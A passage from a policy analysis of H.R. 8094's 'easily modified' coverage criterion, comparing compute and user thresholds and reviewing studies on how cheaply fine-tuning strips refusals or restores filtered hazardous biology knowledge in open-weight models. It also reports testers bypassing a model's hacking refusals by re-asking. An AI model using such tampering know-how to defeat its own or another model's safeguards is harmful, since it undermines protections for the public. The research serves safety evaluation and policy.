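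The cost of a modification could be judged in absolute terms or relative to the cost of the original training. Most individuals couldn't afford a $200,000 modification, but a government easily could, and the sum is tiny beside a $100 million training run. Legislators can set numerical thresholds for modifications. According to *Legal Considerations*, the final version of California's vetoed S.B. 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as covered in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. That threshold identified very large modifications, whereas a definition of "easily" would need a threshold for small ones.

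Data can be the main obstacle when computing is cheap. Anyone can write examples of a model answering questions it used to refuse, but accurate laboratory protocols are harder to get, and some of the most useful details may never have been published.

The bill also does not specify when modification must be easy. Researchers publish new methods and hobbyists turn them into free tools, so a model that took specialists a month to modify at release might take an amateur an hour two years later. A small developer could therefore become a covered entity without doing anything, because someone else published a better technique.

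### Unlocking an ability and teaching a new one

"Modified to exhibit" covers two different operations. One is unlocking, where the model already has the ability but has been trained to refuse to use it, and the modifier removes the refusal. The other is teaching, where the model lacks the ability, perhaps because the developer took the relevant virology out of the training data, and the modifier has to add it.

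One can reasonably argue that only unlocking should count. The dangerous knowledge in an unlocked model comes from the developer's own training run, whereas much of the knowledge in a model that has been taught comes from the modifier's data. That data might work about as well on many other models of similar size. If so, being teachable would not distinguish this model from the others, and its developer would have little distinctive to disclose.

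No clear line separates drawing out an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. A model that learned everything in a graduate biology course except the papers on a few viruses is much closer to being dangerous than a model that learned no biology, and a small amount of data might be enough to make it dangerous. If teaching never counted as modification, a developer could delete a few documents from the training data and claim that its model lacked the ability.

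The bill's wording favours counting both unlocking an existing ability and teaching a new one, provided the change is easy, because it refers to modifying a model and never mentions restoring one. On this reading, developers would also have a reason to choose safeguards that are hard to undo, since a model that nobody could easily unlock or teach would fall outside the criterion. Experiments are needed to determine whether such safeguards exist.

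Federal firearms law distinguishes weapons that used to fire automatically from weapons that never did. In a ruling on the KG-9 pistol, ATF, the agency that regulates guns, explained that "readily restored" applies to weapons that have lost the ability to fire automatically. A weapon that never had that ability comes under "designed" if its design makes automatic fire possible through a simple modification. ATF found that the KG-9 fit this second description and so classified it as a machine gun. Congress could divide the modification criterion in the same way if it wanted different rules for the two cases.

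### How an agency or court could settle it

Other federal rules clarify words like "easily" in several ways, one of which is to list specific changes. A communications rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009) forbids radio scanners that the user can readily alter to tune in to mobile-phone frequencies. Its list of such alterations includes installing a simple component such as a diode, replacing a plug-in chip, and reprogramming a chip with a personal computer. The FTC could write a similar list for AI, such as fine-tuning on a few thousand examples or running a free tool that strips out refusals. The list would become outdated quickly, but the bill requires the FTC to review its rules every year.

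ATF has preferred weighing factors to using a list. Small Arms Review quotes the agency's proposed definition of "readily", a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy". The factors include time, difficulty, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, and expense, and no single one is decisive. They apply well to AI models, with chips as the equipment and training data as the parts. The disadvantage is that a developer could weigh all of them honestly and still fail to predict the FTC's decision.

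Under a federal accessibility rule reproduced on the website Corada, an action is *readily achievable* if it is "easily accomplishable" without much difficulty or expense. The assessment considers the available technology and expertise and the manufacturer's resources, so something can be easy for a large firm but not for a small one. To borrow this approach, the FTC would first have to decide whose resources matter, since the person or firm modifying an AI model could be almost anyone.

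A court probably would not strike down the criterion just because it has no number. According to a Justice Department rule (copy from the Vermont Legislature, 2024), which cites a 1973 Connecticut case, courts have repeatedly upheld "readily" in the machine-gun definition against claims that it was too vague. People can go to prison under that definition, whereas H.R. 8094 would produce civil rules, in which courts usually tolerate more vagueness.

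The greater legal risk is that a court might reject the FTC's own interpretation. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright*, so an agency's reading now prevails only if the judge finds it persuasive, unless Congress gave the agency power to define the term. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Energy Department decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, and lost in 2011 because the court deferred to the department. Today a court would more likely compare the two definitions and choose the better one. If the FTC announced that any modification costing under $100,000 was easy, a developer could likewise argue that the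 limit should be $1,000.

Companies would benefit from a way to find out in advance whether a model is covered. Executive Order 14409 calls for a process for developers to ask the government whether a model still in development meets the order's threshold. H.R. 8094 provides only the 14-day notice before enforcement.

### From a filter to a trigger

The largest change between the two bills is in what the criterion does. Let F stand for the technical features of a foundation model (broad data, size, generality and so on) and D for the modification criterion. The rules for who is covered are then:

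2023: F and D and (over 100,000 monthly outputs or over 30,000 monthly users)

2026: F and (D or over 10 million monthly users or over 10 million monthly downloads or over 10^26 operations)

Under the 2023 rule, a company would have had no duties if its model did not meet D, the dangerous-task condition. This was strange because the bill's findings cited copyright infringement and biased information on loans and housing. A chatbot trained on thousands of novels without permission and used by half the country would have been exempt if it did not meet D. Every company would also have had an incentive to contest D, since succeeding would have ended all its duties.

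Under the 2026 rule, D can only add companies to those covered. It makes no difference to a model that already exceeds one of the three numbers, so the largest developers have little reason to argue about what "easily" means. The uncertainty falls on developers with fewer users and less compute, who are the least able to pay for weapons testing or a long lawsuit. But D is meant for these developers, because the three numbers measure popularity and expense, and only D would cover a cheap, obscure model that could help someone make a pathogen.

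### Two drafting problems

The safeguards clause did not move with the criterion. In the executive order and the 2023 bill, this clause follows the definition that contains the criterion. It prevents a developer from arguing that its model no longer exhibits a dangerous skill because the model now refuses to use it. Singh therefore says the order's definition applies regardless of safeguards.

H.R. 8094 keeps the clause in the definition of a foundation model but moves the "easily modified" criterion to the definition of a covered entity. Read strictly, the clause has almost no effect there, because the rest of the foundation model definition lists technical features, and a refusal or filter doesn't change how many weights a model has or whether it was trained on broad data.

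The developer of a well-guarded hosted model could try to use this. It could argue that its model exhibits no dangerous performance, that customers can't modify it, and that the safeguards clause belongs to a different definition. The FTC would answer that the clause mentions "relevant capabilities", which makes little sense unless it refers to the tasks in the criterion, and that courts try to give every provision some effect. The FTC seems to have the better argument, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by moving one sentence. (They also changed "unsafe capabilities" to capabilities "that may be unsafe for consumer use", a phrase that suits a faulty medical chatbot better than a nerve agent.)

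The other problem is in the FTC's power to update the thresholds. In the 2023 bill, the first threshold was a number of monthly outputs, which the FTC could update. The 2026 bill put the modification criterion in that position but kept the old cross-reference, so the FTC may update the "number of monthly output instances" for a test that contains no such number.

A court would probably ignore the phrase as a leftover, but it still matters because the bill would give the FTC express power to adjust the thresholds for users, downloads and operations, and no usable power to refine the criterion. After *Loper Bright*, a company could cite that difference as evidence that Congress had not left the meaning of "easily" to the agency. If the sponsors replaced the leftover words with a power to define the criterion's terms, they would correct the error and make the FTC's definition much easier to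 defend in court.

### Three models under the three texts

Three invented models show how much depends on the structure. Model A is a hosted model with 7 billion weights, 200,000 monthly users and strong biology skills. It took 5×10^24 operations to train. Model B is a chatbot with 20 million monthly users and no dangerous skill, and nobody could easily give it one. Model C is fully open-source and has a dangerous skill. B and C each have 70 billion weights and took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

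| Model | Executive order | 2023 bill | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small, hosted, strong at biology | Outside the definition: too few weights | Covered | Covered, through the criterion alone |
| B: popular and harmless | Outside the definition: no dangerous skill | Not covered | Covered, through its user count |
| C: fully open-source and dangerous | Within the definition, but no report due below 10^26 operations | Covered if enough people use it, though the FTC could write different rules for open-source models | Exempt |

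B is the model the restructuring was bound to affect. Under the 2023 bill, it fails the criterion and so is not legally a foundation model, despite its 20 million users. Under H.R. 8094, it has twice as many users as it needs to qualify, and its lack of dangerous skills is irrelevant.

Model C meets the criterion in every version. Anyone can download its weights, so it is also the easiest of the three to modify. H.R. 8094 still exempts it, because the bill exempts fully open-source models even when they are dangerous. The 2023 bill only required the FTC to consider alternative provisions for open-source models.

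A falls outside the order's definition because of its size, regardless of how good it is at biology. The order's interim reporting rule would not have applied either, since A used a twentieth of the 10^26-operation threshold. If its developer had trained it mainly on biological sequences, the threshold would have been 10^23 operations, and A used fifty times that amount. The 2023 bill covers A because A has more than six times the required number of users.

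Under H.R. 8094, A is far below all the numerical triggers, so it is covered only if it meets the criterion. The FTC would have to show that "strong" biology skills count as high performance at a task that could pose a significant risk. If A answers users' dangerous questions, that may be enough. If it reliably refuses them, the developer can point out that its customers have no access to the weights, and the outcome may depend on whether the safeguards clause still applies to the criterion.

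## How far safeguards survive modification, and how that is measured

A regulator who wanted to define "easily" numerically would need to know how much effort it takes to make a safeguarded model dangerous. Researchers have repeatedly removed trained refusals, at low cost, from models whose weights were available. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data withstands modification better, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured by how much. Their results depend heavily on how much effort the testers allowed and what they compared the model with.

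### How a post-modification test works

A post-modification test measures what a model can do after someone has tried to undo its safeguards. The tester first decides what type of attacker to imagine and how much money, data and skill that attacker has. (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) attempts to sort such attackers into types.) The tester then measures how well the model performs a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, modifies the model within the attacker's means, and measures it again. Finally, the tester runs the same task on the best model already available.

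In the notation used earlier for the modification criterion, P(w) is performance at the dangerous task with weights w. The result after modification is

P\*(c) = the highest P(w′) among all w′ with cost(w → w′) ≤ c and U(w′) ≥ 0.9 × U(w)

where c is the attacker's budget and U is general ability, such as the score on a broad exam. If B is the score of the best model already available, then P\*(c) − B is a rough measure of marginal risk.

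The condition on U is needed because a modification can make a model willing to comply with harmful requests but too incapable to be useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified one open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to comply with harmful requests as much as possible. Its score on a general exam fell from 59% to 18%, so its help would have been much less useful. They therefore counted a modification as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its exam score.

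No tester can try every possible modification, so any measured value of P\*(c) is a lower bound, and even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that a model is hard to modify. In a dispute over the criterion, this would favour the FTC, which would need only one cheap modification that worked to prove that the model is easy to modify.

### What OpenAI found when it modified gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for the larger model.

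The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could collect specialist data, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. They then used OpenAI's own methods, which few outsiders could match, to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

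The biology results look different depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | How the modified gpt-oss compared on OpenAI's four biology tests |
|---|---|
| The released gpt-oss | Far higher on written questions about biological threats, which the released model refused to answer |
| Human experts | Higher on those written questions, lower at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| o3, a hosted OpenAI model | One point higher on one test, lower on the other three |
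| Rival open-weight models | About level or slightly ahead on three tests, clearly ahead on the fourth |

On the written questions, the released model scored zero and the modified one beat the experts, who scored about 20%. Judged by that comparison alone, the model "could be easily modified" to do something dangerous, if a budget in the millions counts as easy. OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons with the other models. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the modified model averaged about 3 to 5 points more than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

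Hacking scores barely changed. The released model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the improvement from extra training was within the margin of error. Every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it hints.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. H.R. 8094 does not make clear whether adding a tool such as web browsing counts as modifying a model, and the answer would determine how much of the gain a regulator could count.

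OpenAI did not modify the rival models, so its comparison understates what an attacker could get from them and probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses would make it understate what gpt-oss added. The specialist training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. The finding covers one model from 2025, so it is no evidence about the stronger open-weight models that followed.

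Wallace and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can add up. Suppose that each new open-weight model scores 3 points above the best one before it. Each increase would look small, but after ten releases the best available model would score 30 points higher. A regulator who looked only at marginal risk might never find a model worth asking about. Looking only at absolute performance would catch many models that add nothing new, but under a disclosure law that mistake does less harm, because the developer only has to publish information.

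### How much effort to allow

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, generally trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1. Every model, including five with special defences published by other researchers, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack that left its general ability mostly intact. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

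How well a defence appears to work can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. A defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score for harmful compliance from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but the score was at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

Another defence, TAR, lowered one model's worst score by 0.12, but the model's general exam score dropped from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it, partly because some answers were in the wrong format. Few developers would accept such a loss, which may be why strong tamper resistance is rare in products.

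Developers of safeguards tend to report better results than outsiders can reproduce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Developers often report that their safeguards resist hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attacked the safeguards, the best ones held for only several hundred training steps. This is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer run the test.

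Steps are a poor unit for a legal rule. A fine-tuning step covered about 30,000 tokens of text in one of the data-filtering studies below and about 262,000 in another, so "resists 1,000 steps" could mean very different amounts of training. Casper and colleagues list tokens, computing and overall effort as alternatives, and report that the field has no standard procedure. A dollar limit would be easier for a court to understand, but it would allow more modification each year as computing gets cheaper.

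Weakening a model's safeguards sometimes takes almost no effort. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to or noticing.

If an open-weight model's only protection is trained refusals, removing them would cost less than almost any reasonable limit. The remaining question is whether the unlocked model is good enough at something dangerous. The model's size makes some difference. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning and running the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the immediate danger to well-resourced attackers and anyone they share the result with.

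### Refusing and not knowing

Unlocking an ability that a model refuses to use takes little training, because only one general tendency has to change. It takes more to teach a model an ability it lacks, because the training must supply the facts, and a working knowledge of virology consists of thousands of them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest published experiment on this difference among those discussed here. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied what they filtered out of the text. Software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total. In another version, a second program rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering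 took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general exams, but no better than chance on one version of a test of weapons-related biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards the researchers had added after pretraining.

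In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned its models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. One safeguard it tested was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous topics. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the hazardous knowledge it had hidden reappeared, although the new text contained none. The filtered models' scores did not change, because filtering had kept that knowledge from forming.

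Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether an ability found to be dangerous could be deleted from a trained model. They used harmless stand-ins, such as programming in Perl, on models with up to 8 billion weights. No method they tested removed an ability selectively and also kept it from coming back. They concluded that deletion after training cannot yet by itself support the safety case for an open-weight release.

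### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Training data can be filtered more precisely by removing individual words and word-parts instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and training models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. Restoring the medical knowledge after word-level filtering took up to 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading method of deleting knowledge after training.

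Filtering need not interfere with refusals either, so a developer could use both safeguards. After refusal training, the model with the strictest word-level filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they reversed the usual update on medical text, changing the weights by roughly +η∇L to increase the model's error on that subject. At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone to restore the unfiltered model's performance on medical text. At 113 million weights, the attacker needed only 3 times as much, so the method may work better on larger models.

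Twenty times is a large improvement on a very small number. The attacker needed 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million. A common estimate of the work involved is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens = 6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16

One high-end AI chip can do that in under a minute.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied specialised biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

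The next table compares the fine-tuning in three of these studies with the original training. The shares in the last column are calculated from the studies' figures and, for the protein model, the formula above.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text, 6.9 billion weights | 305 million tokens (the longest attack tested) | 0.06% |
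| Glarou and Jaggi | Text, 1 billion weights | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion weights | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 operations | 0.25–0.4% |

All of these modifications are easy when measured against the cost of making the model. They also used far less computing than the fine-tuning threshold in California's vetoed S.B. 1047, which was more than a million times the amount used to restore the protein model.

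Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting that data may be a bigger obstacle than the price of computing. The hazardous-biology documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their makers more than $200,000. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and would need expert help. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. Data for protein models is easier to get, because many viral sequences are already public.

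A rule that defined "easily" by computing cost alone would therefore treat a model trained on carefully filtered data much like one that merely refuses dangerous requests. Including the cost of data could separate them, but the FTC would then have to estimate a cost that researchers haven't established, and that cost would fall sharply if somebody put a good dataset online.

It is also uncertain how these results carry over to bigger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning, even as a share of their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank as text models grew. The largest filtered model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, compared with about 120 billion in gpt-oss-120b.

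### Where filtering fails

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. (Someone who already has the right passage may not need much help from a model, of course.)

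Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It works for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but has worked poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. Some models trained on less toxic text were easier to push into bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues regard hacking as an open problem for filtering, because attacking a system and defending it require so much of the same knowledge.

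A developer can also filter hazardous training data without making the model much less capable in the hazardous subject. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After removing both models' refusals, they found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. A disclosure that a company "filters hazardous data" is therefore of little use unless it also includes the amount removed and the effect on the model's performance. Casper and colleagues found that model cards often omit the amount.

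### What the scores stand for

Nearly all these experiments use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, because training a model to be dangerous is itself a risk. Medical exam questions are reasonable for testing a safeguard, but they are weaker evidence of whether a person could use the model to build a weapon.

Many studies test for hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology relevant to weapons. Guessing at random should give 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. A model could therefore appear to keep or regain hazardous knowledge just by getting better at taking tests. To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

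A more direct method is to measure how much a model helps people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 67 experts graded them. The framework calls for researchers to set the criteria before collecting data, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the results. Measuring help this way is much closer to what legislators presumably mean by "high levels of performance" at a dangerous task. But a study with nearly 600 people is too expensive to repeat for every modification of every model, and because the participants never carried out their plans, it doesn't show whether they could have produced a weapon.

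A regulator could use quizzes to find the models that clearly fall below the level of concern and save studies with people for the close cases.

### Who publishes such tests

H.R. 8094 does not require a post-modification test, and few developers have published one voluntarily. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned safety-related curation of training data, though sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training meant to resist tampering. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of a tampered model. The other nine families included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and some of those companies may have run tests without publishing them.

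The survey ends in October 2025, so it does not show how many of the models released in 2026 came with such tests. The August 2026 version of the paper still states that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still lacked a comparison with models already available.

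Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. It recommends marginal-risk comparisons and treats data curation as the most durable layer of protection. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine models without a published tampering test, so the company has endorsed a higher standard than it met in 2025.

### Hosted models

A provider that sells fine-tuning of a hosted model can check the customer's data, add its own safety examples and test the result before the customer uses it. But Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people trained harmful behaviour into hosted models with data that moderation systems did not flag. A fair test of such a service would give the attacker the same access as a customer and leave the provider's checks switched on.

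Someone who stole a model's weights would have the same access as someone who downloaded an open-weight model, so the results for open-weight models are the best available guide to what would happen after a theft. Filtering the training data would still offer some protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep hazardous knowledge out of a hosted model's weights and let trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers, use it through a separate database. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

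## Compute, user and revenue thresholds as alternatives

H.R. 8094 uses numerical thresholds alongside the modification criterion, while California's S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act use numerical thresholds instead of it. None of these thresholds directly measures how dangerous a model is.

| Number | Where it appears | Who holds the figures | When the developer can know | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
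| Over 10^26 training operations | H.R. 8094, S.B. 53, FRONTIER Act | The developer, and the cloud company if it rents chips | Before training | Efficient models and cheap modifications |
| Over 10 million monthly users | H.R. 8094 | The developer and businesses that build on its model | After release, month by month | Dangerous models with few users |
| Over 10 million monthly downloads | H.R. 8094 | Websites that carry the files | After release, month by month | Copies that people pass on elsewhere |
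| Over 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | 2023 bill | Whoever runs the model | After release, month by month | Outputs of downloaded copies |
| Revenue, with or without AI spending | FRONTIER Act (both), S.B. 53 (revenue only) | Company accountants | At the start of each month or year | Well-funded developers that sell little |

### Counting operations

All three texts with a 10^26 threshold count the original training run plus the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they begin to apply at different times. The definitions in S.B. 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, cover a developer that "intends to use" that much computing, and the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a developer that has started the run. H.R. 8094 applies only once a company provides a model that "was trained" above the threshold, so regulators would get less warning.

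A developer can estimate the total in advance with the formula used earlier, six operations per weight per token. About two of the six are used to predict the token and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the formula to both pre-training and fine-tuning. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. For these, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts only the active weights.

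The total is open to interpretation. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many practice answers before it learns from them, and the bills don't specify whether the computing used to write them counts. A company near the threshold could in good faith calculate a total on either side of it.

Outsiders have a harder time measuring training compute. The Beam developers reported that their chips did useful work at 21% of their peak speed during steady pre-training, and 18% when warming up after restarts was included. An inspector who multiplied the number of chips by their advertised speed and the length of the run would overestimate the total about fivefold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models. Its list of models, which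 runs to about mid-2025, has 33 at or above 10^25 operations, but only two with a numerical estimate above 10^26.

### Why operations don't reveal a missing safeguard

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of text to remove its refusals:

operations = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18

That is about 0.000004% of the 10^26-operation threshold. A chip doing 10^15 useful operations a second would finish the work in 70 minutes. Even the longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, at 305 million tokens, would use about 0.0001% of the threshold on a model of this size.

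H.R. 8094 counts a developer's own fine-tuning toward its compute total, but fine-tuning adds very little. A developer that had already used 9 × 10^25 operations would have to repeat the 70-minute fine-tuning job about 2.4 million times to cross the threshold.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of 4 × 10^18 operations would cover almost anyone who trained a model on one good chip for more than an hour, including a hospital training a model to write discharge letters. The operation count can't separate harmless training from dangerous training, because ten million tokens of discharge letters take as many operations as ten million tokens of answers about nerve agents. The limit would also miss anyone who downloads a model that somebody else has already "uncensored", since they do no training themselves.

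### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold has the more modest purpose of identifying the models most likely to have new and poorly understood abilities. *Legal Considerations* notes that the most capable models of 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have been a significant step beyond known models. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that the threshold also separates dangerous models from harmless ones only if the models developers can train below it remain non-dangerous.

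Several Chinese open-weight models now test that condition. The figures in the next table come from the developers' reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and from NVIDIA's model card for GLM-5.2 (2026). The card gives the same size and token count as *GLM-5* (2026), the developer's report on the predecessor of GLM-5.2. The operation counts come from the formula above.

| Model | Active weights | Pre-training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
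|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Up to 16 billion | 45 trillion | At most 4.3 × 10^24 | 4% |

These totals leave out later training, which the laws would count. But GLM-5.2's developer would have had to use over 13 times as much compute for later training as for pre-training to reach 10^26 operations, which seems unlikely.

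CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a hosted OpenAI model released six months earlier. In hacking, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best hosted models, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

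The most expensive models still lead. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, and AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains that hosted models made in April 2026. But GLM-5.2 can do what the best hosted models could do half a year earlier, so it can still do harm, and it used less than a tenth of the computing that S.B. 53 or the FRONTIER Act requires for coverage. H.R. 8094 could cover it only through its users, its downloads or the modification criterion.

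Better training methods explain part of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. The small model then benefits from computing that isn't counted in its own total. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model trained this way, using previously recorded predictions from a larger model called Muse Spark. None of the three 10^26 tests expressly adds the larger model's computing to the smaller one's.

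A third route is to use more compute when running the model, for example by having it reason longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are insufficient alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats pre-training compute as a good example of a proxy that went wrong.

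Whether cheap models will keep catching up with expensive ones depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that on any test with a maximum score, the scores of cheap and expensive models eventually converge, because both approach the maximum. On open-ended measures, such as the longest task a model can complete, expensive models can stay ahead forever. The paper estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

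Suppose a model trained with less compute makes a mistake on 2% of steps and one trained with more makes a mistake on 1%. On an exam, they would score 98% and 99%. In a 100-step cyberattack that fails after any mistake, they would succeed 13% and 37% of the time. A compute threshold is therefore probably better at identifying models that could carry out long attacks on their own than models that could answer a novice's questions about a known pathogen. The evidence on exams is mixed. In one comparison of frontier models, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that more compute was associated with higher scores on a graduate-level science test but not on two mathematics tests.

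### Counting users, downloads and outputs

User counts measure how many people a defect could affect. A biased mortgage assistant does more damage with 20 million users than with 2,000, but a model that gives weapons advice can lead to serious harm even if only one determined user acts on it.

H.R. 8094 doesn't define a "monthly user". 5,000 nurses at a hospital might share one account, and one person might use the same model at work, on a phone and without logging in. The count includes users of other companies' products that run on the model, so the developer would need figures from its business customers, who may not want to share them. The bill also counts users per model but doesn't specify whether an updated version is a new model. A developer with 12 million users spread evenly over two versions could argue that neither exceeds 10 million.

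Download counts raise a different problem because they can understate how many people use a model. The bill counts downloads only if a user typically downloads the model once, presumably to exclude software that fetches a fresh copy every time it starts. But a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one to the total, and copies shared privately add nothing.

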